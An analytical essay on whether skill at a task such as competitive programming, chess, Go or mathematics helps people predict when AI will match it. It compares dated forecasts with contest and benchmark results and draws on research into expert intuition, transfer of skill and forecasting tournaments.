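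Problems rated up to 2000 count as easy, and a world-class competitor typically solves one in about 15 minutes. Problems rated above 3000 count as hard, and more than 99.9% of participants fail to solve them. The models had one attempt at each problem and no external tools:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
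| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |

If the Elo formula applies to problems too, a person with a rating of 2116 would have about a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000. The zeros in the hard column are therefore about what anyone should expect from a model with that rating, and they are weak evidence of how soon a better model will solve hard problems. The models' weakness on observation problems was a better reason to doubt that this would happen soon. Most models performed below 1500 on them, and even o4-mini-high fell to about 1500 on interactive problems, where a program has to exchange messages with the judge.

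By August, some competitors were saying that their earlier expectations had been wrong. In *Navigating competitive programming in the era of LLMs* (2025), a competitor who reports a rating of 2100 to 2200 and a place in an ICPC World Finals recalls expecting mathematics and computing olympiads to be the last thing AI would be good at. The competitor writes that many others expected this too, reasoning that the best problems are original and need creativity, while AI relies mostly on its training data. This competitor heard about AlphaCode in 2022, remained somewhat sceptical of o1 and, after o3 came out in spring 2025, accepted that AI was the better programmer.

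Um_nik made a similar concession around late summer or autumn of the same year. He told a critic, "I guess you were right" in predicting that within a year language models would solve problems "on your level". It isn't clear whether "your" referred to him or to the critic. The critic's forecast is unusual among those in these discussions because it had a deadline and Um_nik, who had taken the other side, agreed that it had come true. Um_nik added that the critic had been wrong to expect him to change his attitude once AI affected him.

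### AI against the best competitors

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes several 2025 contests in which AI systems already performed at or near the top. At IOI 2025, an OpenAI system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 people, a year after o1-ioi performed at an average level. At the ICPC World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, which would have put it first. GPT-5 solved 11 of them. An experimental model solved the last, which no human team managed, after nine submissions.

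These results came only months after the zeros on LiveCodeBench Pro, but the two are compatible because OpenAI used several models together and could resubmit after a wrong answer.

People stayed ahead of AI slightly longer in heuristic contests, where entrants look for the best approximate answer to problems that are impractical to solve exactly. Psyho won the ten-hour 2025 AtCoder final in Japan with about 1.81 trillion points, and an OpenAI model came second of twelve with about 1.65 trillion, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). Sakana AI later reported that its agent had won another AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people, using $1,300 of computing.

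The first claim that an AI system had repeatedly beaten everyone on Codeforces came in spring 2026, when Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported in *GrandCode* that their system placed first in three live rounds that March. Its components propose a conjecture about a problem, test it on small cases, write a solution, and try to break that solution before submitting it. Only one of the three rounds was meant to include the strongest competitors, as the other two were in Division 2. Codeforces prohibits AI entries, and to avoid attention the team waited until the human entrants had nearly finished before submitting the full set of solutions from one account. The team therefore also gives a higher total for solutions submitted separately as soon as they were ready, which leaves out some penalties for wrong attempts. The system came first even on the lower total, though this is the team's own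 account.

The result at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in mid-2026 is much stronger evidence. AtCoder invited an OpenAI system to an open exhibition match against the finalists, with a prize for any person who could beat it and finish first. According to The Decoder, the system had no internet access and solved all five problems, including two that nobody else solved. It scored 8,300 points, while the human runner-up, tour1st, scored 4,300.

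The contest also directly tested the weakness the medallists had found a year earlier. Psyho said its problems took a great deal of thought but were relatively easy to code. Two hours in, the system had failed repeatedly on two of them. It solved one after about three hours and the other before the contest ended. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said these two were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had tried. He thought OpenAI's systems from six months earlier could not have solved most of the set.

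That August, a team at NVIDIA ran its own system during IOI 2026. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 535 out of 600, compared with 498 for the best human contestant. The team followed the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants, but the IOI did not supervise the run or count it in the rankings. In each of up to five rounds, a model writes up to 200 programs, a selection procedure picks ten that differ from one another, and the model uses their scores to help write the next batch.

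The rounds raise scores substantially. On the IOI 2025 problems, the general version of the team's larger model scored 304 with a single program per problem and 502 after five rounds. A smaller NVIDIA model also scored much higher with more attempts. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that it scored 439.28 on those problems, less than one point above the gold threshold, with up to 2,000 attempts at each part of a problem. When Ficek and colleagues tested it with single attempts, it scored about 223.

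AI systems can score both far above and below the average olympiad contestant in the same year. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on several IOI tasks with one attempt and a medium amount of reasoning. It scored below the average contestant on all but one task. Contestants had five hours for three tasks and could submit 50 times on each, so the result is better evidence of how GPT-5.5 does in one such attempt than of the best AI could do.

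Models have also improved at solving problems in a single attempt. Ficek and colleagues found that GLM 5.2, an openly available model, scored 83.8% on LiveCodeBench Pro across all difficulty levels. In the original 2025 tests, the best model reached about that score only on the easy problems, although the two tests may have used different problems.

### How much the predictions prove

Set beside these results, the dated predictions look like this:

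| Made in | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | No consistent success on much harder problems for about 20 years | Wrong within three years |
| February 2022 | AI won't beat tourist this century | AI beat every AtCoder finalist in just over four years |
| February 2022 | AI won't pass tourist for about ten years | Wrong by more than five years on the same evidence |
| December 2024 | A model at legendary grandmaster level within two years | Probably right |
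| Early 2025 | AI passes the best competitors on 8 August 2025 | Slightly early if the 2025 ICPC counts, almost a year early if AtCoder is the test |
| Early 2025 | The same by January 2026 | About half a year early by the AtCoder test |
| Early 2025 | The same before 2030 | Right |
| Early 2025 | The same in about 2045 | Late by almost two decades |

The largest errors came from people who expected slow progress. Guesses that were too early missed by less, partly because people could only guess future years. Being 20 years too early would have meant guessing 2006, whereas nothing limited how late a guess could be.

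The table doesn't show the average opinion of competitive programmers, because people chose whether to comment, and those with an alarming or dismissive opinion may have been more likely to do so. Many of the commenters were also not experts. Anyone can open a Codeforces account, and one person in the 2022 thread described himself as a "grey programmer", meaning someone in the lowest rating group. The 20-year comment may have come from a leading competitor or a beginner. Without the commenter's rating at the time, it is only weak evidence of what task experts thought.

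Commenters may also not be who they say they are. In the 2022 thread, someone replied claiming to be a top Go player beaten by AlphaGo alongside Lee Sedol, and another user asked whether this was the real person.

Upvotes don't measure agreement. In 2022, an obvious joke, "AI is such a noob", gained 871 net upvotes, more than three times as many as the 20-year comment. That comment also ended with a joke, about AI ridding contests of geometry problems, and some people may have upvoted it for that. A suggestion that AlphaCode would reach a rating of 3600, as programs had in chess, ended up with a score of −8, but a picture of a future leaderboard full of AI legendary grandmasters gained 223.

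A systematic survey would avoid most of these problems by sampling competitors with known ratings, asking each for the probability of a clearly defined result by a fixed date, and keeping the answers until then. No such survey seems to exist. The nearest thing is an informal poll from January 2024, in which silxi asked which of four feats would be hardest for AI: gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, gold at the IOI, winning a Codeforces contest open to both divisions, or writing a good contest. The poll did not collect dates or probabilities, though silxi invited people to say in the comments when AI would manage the feats.

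People outside the contest scene did not obviously do better over the longer run. A forecast that gave AI a 1% chance of winning a Codeforces contest in 2024 would earn an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001. But it covered a single year in which the best systems were still well short of first place, and many of the pessimists on Codeforces would presumably have given a similar number. The Metaculus forecasts that Prieto analysed, which covered AI benchmarks more generally, were also too low.

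Extrapolating from past ratings would have been inaccurate too. Between February 2022 and December 2023, AI's rating rose from 1300 to Chilli's estimate of 1630, or about 15 points a month. Extending that trend gives 3000 in the middle of 2031, about five years too late if AtCoder is the test. A year later, a line from AlphaCode 2 to o3's claimed 2727 rose about 91 points a month and reached 3000 in March 2025. That was at least a year too early, judging by live Codeforces contests. The ratings came from different tests, which makes any such line unreliable, but even the slower one was much closer than forecasts of 20 years or a century.

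Two of the forecasters understood both programming contests and AI. Chilli made an excellent estimate of AlphaCode 2's level, then a vague forecast that was true only briefly, at best. Minaiev expected OpenAI's system to solve every problem at the AtCoder final, and it did. But he was predicting only one contest, and he had seen the system solve earlier ones in under an hour.

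## Whether skill at a task helps to predict when machines will do it

Codeforces users often described AlphaCode's abilities accurately and then misjudged how fast its successors would improve. That is what one would expect if being good at a task teaches people little about when machines will be good at it. The argument has three premises:

1. Skill at a task is mostly knowledge of how people do it.
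2. Predicting when a machine will do the task requires knowledge of how machines improve.
3. People learn these two things from different feedback, so practising the task doesn't teach them the second.

If this is right, a champion's forecast seems to deserve no more weight than one from any other intelligent person who has read the same news.

The date at which a machine reaches a given level of skill depends on how far it has to go and how fast it is improving. If a system needs another 1,000 rating points and gains 500 a year, it will take two years. Someone who thinks it needs 2,000 points will predict four years, even if they have the right rate. Task experts could therefore be useful without knowing anything about the rate, if they judge the distance better than other people.

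### What people learn from feedback

The third premise draws on research into when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman and Klein proposed an answer in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). It surprised them both, because they had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements are often wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options.

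They agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person needs long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nursing in newborn intensive care units meets both conditions. Some nurses could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock picking doesn't meet the first condition, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

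Competitive programming meets both conditions very well. Similar problems recur, and the judge accepts or rejects a program almost immediately. Kahneman and Klein cite an earlier review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which lists mathematicians and chess masters among the professions that develop real expertise, and stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those that perform poorly. Shanteau also found that experts do better when the thing they are judging stays the same, and AI systems keep changing.

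Someone who predicted in 2022 what AI would do in 2025 had to wait three years for one piece of feedback. By then developers were using different methods, so it was hard to know what to learn from it.

Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers only some parts of a job. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman was especially interested in professionals who use their knowledge for a new purpose. They get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, which makes them confident, but feedback on their long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous. A programming champion who is asked about AI in 2030 is in much the same position. Feeling certain about a forecast doesn't show that it is right, because correct and incorrect intuitions feel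 alike.

But AI experts aren't much better off. Although machine-learning researchers soon learn whether a training run worked, they wait as long as everyone else to learn whether a five-year forecast was right. The third premise is therefore a reason to distrust anyone's hunch about when machines will do a task.

Kahneman and Klein's claim is also about intuition. A competitive programmer who fits a line through past ratings is not relying on intuition, and nothing in their account suggests that she would do this worse than other people.

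### Whether skill carries over to distant tasks

Years of solving hard problems might still improve a person's judgement in general. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea, though not with forecasts of AI. They distinguish near transfer, where a skill helps with a closely related task, such as driving a different car, from far transfer, where it helps with a loosely related one. The usual example of hoped-for far transfer is learning Latin to get better at mathematics.

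*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined the results of experiments in which children and young adolescents trained in chess, music or working memory (holding and using information over a short time) and were then tested on other abilities, such as intelligence, mathematics and reading.

Music lessons raised children's scores by only 0.03 standard deviations compared with a different new activity, but by 0.25 compared with no alternative activity. Some of the larger gain may come from children being excited by something new or expecting to improve. For working-memory training, the gains were 0.05 and 0.18 respectively. Only one chess study compared chess with another new activity, and it found a gain of 0.10. Working-memory training did reliably improve performance on other memory tasks, by over 0.4 standard deviations.

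Sala and Gobet explain the results with an old theory that skills transfer between two tasks to the extent that the tasks share elements. Much of a chess master's skill lies in recognizing tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, which is useless outside chess.

These findings are only indirect evidence about forecasting. The trainees were children, not world-class adults, and nobody measured whether they became better at predicting anything. The results for music are also disputed. *Near and far transfer* reanalysed data from a later study by Sala and Gobet and found a significant benefit, partly because their analysis had not properly separated near from far transfer.

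Strong chess players score higher on tests of general ability. Sala and Gobet report a gap of half a standard deviation between players and non-players, which would put the average player above about 69% of non-players. They think the most likely reason is that people with higher ability are more likely to take up chess and to excel at it. Champions may therefore forecast better than the average person because of their general ability rather than their skill at the task. A fair test would compare them with equally able people who have never done the task.

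The theory of shared elements also suggests looking for transfer in judgments of how hard a problem is, since doing a task and forecasting when machines will do it both involve such judgments.

### Why difficulty for people can mislead

Human judgements of difficulty predict which problems machines solve first, at least in contest mathematics. Epoch AI compared AI results on competition problems with people's ratings of their difficulty. Public models solved more than 95% of problems rated up to 5, and GPT-5 solved at least 67% of those rated 6 or 7. So the first premise is too strong if it means that we can learn nothing about machines from knowing how people solve problems.

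The ratings are much less useful for predicting *when* a machine will solve a problem, because it can make far more attempts than a person. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts. Its chance of at least one success is 1% with 10 attempts, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000, and success is almost certain with 10,000. An expert who watches a few attempts will see only failures and may reasonably conclude that the model can't solve the problem. If the next model succeeds in 1% of attempts, it needs only 100 attempts to reach a 63% chance, which may look to the expert like a sudden breakthrough.

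GPT-5's results on the contest problems rated 6 or 7 fit the formula. A 67% success rate implies a 99% chance of at least one success in four attempts, and Epoch found that GPT-5 solved every problem at least once in four attempts.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using it on an average score gives the wrong answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of a set of research-level mathematics problems in one run. If its chance had been 13% on every problem, a second run should have raised the share solved at least once to about 24%, but the actual figure was 17%. The model probably had a good chance on a few problems and almost none on the rest. More attempts don't help on a problem where *p* is zero. Epoch AI found that models had solved 57% of the wider FrontierMath set at least once, and estimated that about 20% of the set was probably out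 of reach of the models of the time, however often they tried.

Someone also has to find the correct attempt. For the model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, even an automatic check that is right 99% of the time is not good enough. Suppose the check always accepts a correct answer but also accepts 1% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it will accept about one correct answer and ten wrong ones, so picking at random among the accepted answers gives the right one only about 9% of the time.

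Programming contests use hidden tests to grade programs, and o1-ioi scored far higher when it could submit 10,000 programs per problem. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language. For many other tasks, only a skilled person can tell a good answer from a bad one, and that person may not have time to read thousands of answers.

In *Math 2.0*, Terence Tao (2026), one of the most highly regarded living mathematicians, says that mathematics changed before many other professions partly because people and computers can verify proofs objectively, solving a problem requires no physical experiment, and a huge mathematical literature is available in digital form. He contrasts this with AI's performance on tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or have little data. Tao does not include how hard people find a task, but someone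 who knows a task well can say whether it has the features he describes, which is useful for forecasting.

### Chess and Go

In August 1968, David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, beat the AI pioneer John McCarthy in a friendly game at a conference party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). McCarthy took half the bet, and Donald Michie, the AI researcher hosting the party, took the other half.

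Levy won the bet in 1978, when he played a program called CHESS 4.7 in Toronto. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, he drew the first game, won the next two and lost the fourth before winning the match. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* adds that programs did not beat any top human players until the late 1980s.

The case counts against the argument, because a task expert made a clear forecast with a deadline and beat two leading AI experts. But Levy was a computer science graduate as well as a chess player, and in 1973 he defended his forecast by pointing to the lack of conceptual progress in computer chess over two decades. That is evidence about how machines improve, which is the kind of knowledge the second premise requires. He also thought at the time that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and he was probably right.

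Other strong chess players made worse predictions. In interviews by Epoch AI, the mathematician Richard Borcherds recalled talking to several, 20 or 30 years earlier, who thought that computers would soon stop improving at chess because there were things about the game they would never understand, but computers kept improving.

In Go, the best players were wrong within weeks. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and in March 2016 it was due to play Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Several people said in advance what they expected:

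| Person | Background | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol | The player facing AlphaGo | Lee wins 5–0 or 4–1 |
| Ke Jie | Ranked first in the world | Human wins 5–0 or 4–1 |
| Hajin Lee | Secretary general of the International Go Federation | 50% for each side |
| Jonathan Schaeffer | Computer scientist who built the program that solved draughts | Lee wins |

AlphaGo won 4–1. The first forecast comes from CTV News, the second from Asia Pacific Memo, and the other two from Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*.

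Lee had studied the October games and thought the program was a few levels below him. That may have been a fair reading of those games, but he wrongly assumed that the program had not had enough time to improve since then. He had no experience of how much such a program could improve in five months, and no professional opponent had ever improved nearly that fast. He did say that the result of a match in another year or two would be very hard to guess.

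Two of the Go experts changed their forecasts after learning more about AlphaGo. Hajin Lee first assumed that the challengers had no idea how strong a top professional was. After hearing more about the program, she decided that she didn't know how strong it was either, and moved to even odds. Lee Sedol watched a presentation on how the program worked shortly before the match and stopped predicting a 5–0 win. In both cases the new information was about the machine, which fits the argument.

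Professionals could also misjudge how far they were from perfect play. In the European Go Federation's *AlphaGo and the future of go*, one top European player said that before the match he had believed the best professionals were not far from it, which would have left little room for a machine to surpass them. He also said that his opinion changed after almost every game.

Schaeffer's forecast shows that AI experts could make the same mistake. He knew from chess and draughts how programs overtake champions, and he thought AlphaGo might do the same "within a year or two", but he would still have bet on Lee in March. We can't tell from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open whether generalists did better, because the 98% chance its 571 forecasters gave AlphaGo was their final figure, when the program already led 2–0.

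Levy and Lee Sedol both predicted that a machine would not yet beat them. Someone who always predicted this would have been right in 1978 and wrong in 2016, so neither result alone is much evidence of how skilled the forecaster was.

### Research mathematics

Mathematicians have been unusually open about what they expected from AI, and some of their expectations could soon be checked. In November 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write. Specialists typically need hours or days to solve one of these problems, and the best AI models at the time solved less than 2% of them.

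Tao looked at some of the hardest problems and thought that "in the near term", without a real expert in the area, the only way to solve them would be to combine a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, with AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers, who like Tao has a Fields Medal, said the problems he saw were outside his area and he had no idea how to solve them.

Epoch AI later added a harder set, Tier 4, with problems that can take experts weeks. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the original tiers and 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, less than two years after Tao's comment.

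Tao's expectation therefore held for a while and then failed quickly. Like the undated predictions on Codeforces, it can't be scored.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to many of the problems, but this did not appear to give GPT-5.4 Pro an unfair advantage on Tier 4. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those OpenAI could not see, although the difference was not statistically significant.

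Around the time of the announcement, Epoch also asked mathematicians when AI would do research without human help. Tao thought this very unlikely within three to four years. Borcherds guessed about ten years. He reasoned that AI would not overtake people in the next year and almost certainly would in the next hundred, so he picked something in between. He also cited the history of chess. Neither argument used much of his knowledge of mathematics, and a generalist forecaster might have reasoned the same way.

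The period covered by Tao's forecast ends in a year or two. By October 2026 he was writing that people with no special expertise could increasingly use AI to solve open problems that had seemed difficult. That is a large part of what he had doubted, though research also involves choosing which problems are worth solving. He added that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation.

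In a post that September, Tao (2026) wrote that there was no clear boundary between problems that AI could solve and problems it could not. He blamed both the speed of change and AI companies that don't publish their failures or explain how they reached their solutions. Kahneman and Klein describe the same obstacle. Mathematicians who see only the successes, however good they are at mathematics, can't learn which kinds of problem AI fails to solve.

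### An AI expert's forecast about radiologists

Knowing how machines improve is not enough to predict when they will do a task either. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Gans, an economist in the audience, remembers that neither of the two other leading AI researchers on stage objected.

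Radiologists are still in demand. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). An AI tool that one Mayo radiologist helped to build saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

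Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, and the employment figures are mainly evidence against the advice. Hospitals could hire more radiologists even if AI read every scan better, for instance if faster reading led doctors to order more scans. But Hinton accepts that he was wrong about the timing. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he now says he focused too narrowly on image analysis and overestimated the speed of change, but he still thinks he was right about the general direction.

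Hinton knew a great deal about how fast image recognition was improving, but he had less reason to know how much of a radiologist's work involves something other than recognising images. He underestimated the distance machines had to cover, and a radiologist could have corrected that part of the forecast.

### Programmers at work and a virology test

Software developers made a different kind of forecast for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

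The developers expected their tasks to take 24% less time with AI, but the tasks took 19% longer. The economists and AI experts METR also asked were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%.

The task experts were wrong about their own work, but closer than people with knowledge of AI or economics. After finishing, they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Doing the tasks did not correct this belief because they could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI.

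METR ran a follow-up from August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that developers returning from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. The estimated saving for new recruits was 4%. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The developers who expected a 24% saving in the first trial may therefore have been early rather than badly wrong.

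Biosecurity experts made a larger error in a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked them when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. Their median answer was about 2030, but by the time the institute published the study that July, testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done it. Superforecasters in the study had also expected it to take years.

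These experts studied biological threats, and many were probably not virologists, so the study is not a clean test of task expertise. Still, they could have avoided most of their mistake by knowing how well current models did on the test, without a scaling law or a theory of machine learning. An organiser could reduce such errors with little effort by running the latest models first and showing everyone the scores before asking for a date.

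### What task experts can contribute

Task experts are most useful for judgements they have learned to make through their own work, such as whether an impressive result is real. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for one of the hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and another AI tool translated it into Lean and fixed small errors. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* describes how Tao assessed the result.

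Tao accepted that AI had solved the problem more or less by itself, unlike in an earlier case, when OpenAI researchers said a model had "found" a solution that it had only located in the literature. But he warned that Erdős problems differ enormously in difficulty and that many have received almost no attention, so a problem can stay open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried it. A trend forecaster who measured AI's progress by the age of the problems it solved would therefore overestimate that progress. Tao thought that only one or two percent of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with minimal help.

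Experts can also write questions that stay informative after an older benchmark is saturated. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) started from 652 open problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose 68 of them for their interest and difficulty, and an AI system has to settle each one with a proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra settled two (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. Without this second test, a forecaster might have concluded from the saturation of Tier 4 that AI had little left to achieve in mathematics.

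Writing and checking test problems is difficult even for experts. Scientific American describes mathematicians struggling to come up with problems that o4-mini could not solve. When FrontierMath was new, a second review of some of its problems found errors in about one in 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that after a later check of the whole benchmark, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12. A forecaster who assumed that a perfect score was possible on the original version would have been wrong, however good the models became. Experts also disagree about which problems matter. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Bloom says of another set of open problems that every mathematician will probably wonder why some were included.

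Task experts know what a benchmark leaves out. Radiologists know what they do besides reading images, and the developers in METR's trial worked on large projects with unwritten standards that short coding tests don't cover. Forecasters need this information to draw conclusions about a profession from a benchmark score.

Experts have less of an advantage in predicting which parts of their work AI will never take over. An October 2026 report by the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, quoted in Tao's *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (2026), says that human expertise "will remain essential" for identifying promising questions, providing key ideas and assessing the reliability of AI's results. This is a well-informed description of what mathematicians contribute now, but as a forecast it has no date or probability, and the people making it have an obvious interest in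 its being true. The chess players Borcherds talked to also knew their game extremely well, and they too said there were things computers would never understand.

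## AI researchers and superforecasters on the same questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked AI experts and superforecasters the same questions at the same time, first in its 2022 tournament and then in a panel whose monthly surveys began in June 2025. In the tournament, both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. By spring 2026, the superforecasters had largely caught up with the panel's experts, and on one question they expected faster progress.

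### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They discussed their forecasts in teams. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, because they wanted to see whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds. Participants made their final forecasts at the end of October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

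By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute scored experts' accuracy only on questions in their own field, so the experts in the table below are all AI experts. The first three rows are benchmark results, and QuALITY tests whether a model understands long passages of text. Logarithmic loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better on both measures in the table.

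| Outcome | AI experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Brier, experts | Brier, superforecasters | Log loss, experts | Log loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.618 | 0.823 | 1.54 | 2.38 |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% | 0.563 | 0.861 | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.319 | 0.638 | 0.83 | 1.60 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.835 | 0.955 | 2.45 | 3.77 |
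| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.584 | 0.819 | 1.55 | 2.60 |

Both groups did worse on every row than someone who answered 50% to every question, who would get a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic loss of 0.69. The AI experts did better than the superforecasters on all four rows.

The size of the experts' advantage depends on the scoring rule. Of the four questions, the Olympiad question has the smallest gap under the Brier score (0.12) and the largest under logarithmic loss (1.32). Both groups gave AI a very small chance of gold, so their squared errors are both close to the maximum. But the gap in logarithmic loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities, and the experts' figure was 3.7 times as high. At fair odds, a £1 bet on an AI gold medal would have won about £42 using the superforecasters' figure and about £11 using the experts'.

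These ratios also show how much the results should shift trust between the two groups. Someone who trusted them equally before the Olympiad result should afterwards put about 79% of their trust in the experts' figure, since 8.6 / (8.6 + 2.3) = 0.79. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios from all four rows would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. The fair odds are much lower because all four results depended on how fast language models were improving.

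The table is also only a rough way to grade the benchmark forecasts, because the questions asked for a score and the table treats each result as a yes-or-no event. It favours whoever expected more change, because it lists only things that happened and leaves out anything the AI experts expected that did not happen.

The Olympiad result was not a fluke. In 2025, AI systems won gold, but none solved the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. In July 2026, several systems got a perfect score, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

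### Why the groups were level overall

Across all resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. This gap was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Such an average could easily hide the AI experts' advantage. If one group beats another by 0.235 Brier points on four questions, as in the table, and ties on the other 34, its average advantage across all 38 is only about 0.025.

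Experts also did worse than superforecasters on some questions about climate technology:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

AI experts and climate technology experts each expected more progress in their own field than superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate than superforecasters and the climate experts less accurate. The AI experts' advantage may therefore reflect optimism about their field as well as knowledge of it. To separate the two, an organiser would need AI questions where progress fell short of people's expectations as well as questions where it exceeded them.

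The many questions about unlikely events help to explain why individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules. Suppose there are 20 such questions and a forecaster gives each event a 5% chance. If none of them happens, her squared errors add up to 0.05, while a rule that always predicts "no change" has no error, which no forecaster can beat. If one of the events does happen, she does better than the rule, with a total of about 0.95 against 1. A rule that ignores rare events can therefore look better than it is when only a few years of questions have resolved.

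A forecaster could have beaten the no-change rule on questions about things that changed a lot, such as AI benchmarks, but participants expected too little change on those questions. The institute's comparison with simple rules covers all 38 questions together, so it doesn't show whether trend extrapolation also beat the AI experts on the AI questions.

### How much the participants knew about AI

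Some participants complained that others in the tournament knew little about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it was a mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed them to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work, which made the problem seem solvable.

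McCluskey didn't think the experts knew much more than he did either. He found the superforecasters' suspicion understandable, because anyone who follows AI through the news would have seen decades of exaggerated claims.

Others doubted the participants' forecasting skill. One said he believed the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster although he had no record as one, and that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. Another recalled people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is contradictory. These are a few people's recollections, and the organisers may have removed the worst answers before their analysis.

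Participants' forecasts of spending on AI training also suggest that many didn't know how fast the field was growing. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI:

| Quantity | Superforecasters | Experts of all kinds | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training spending | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 34–91.4% |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.6 to 4.5 times |

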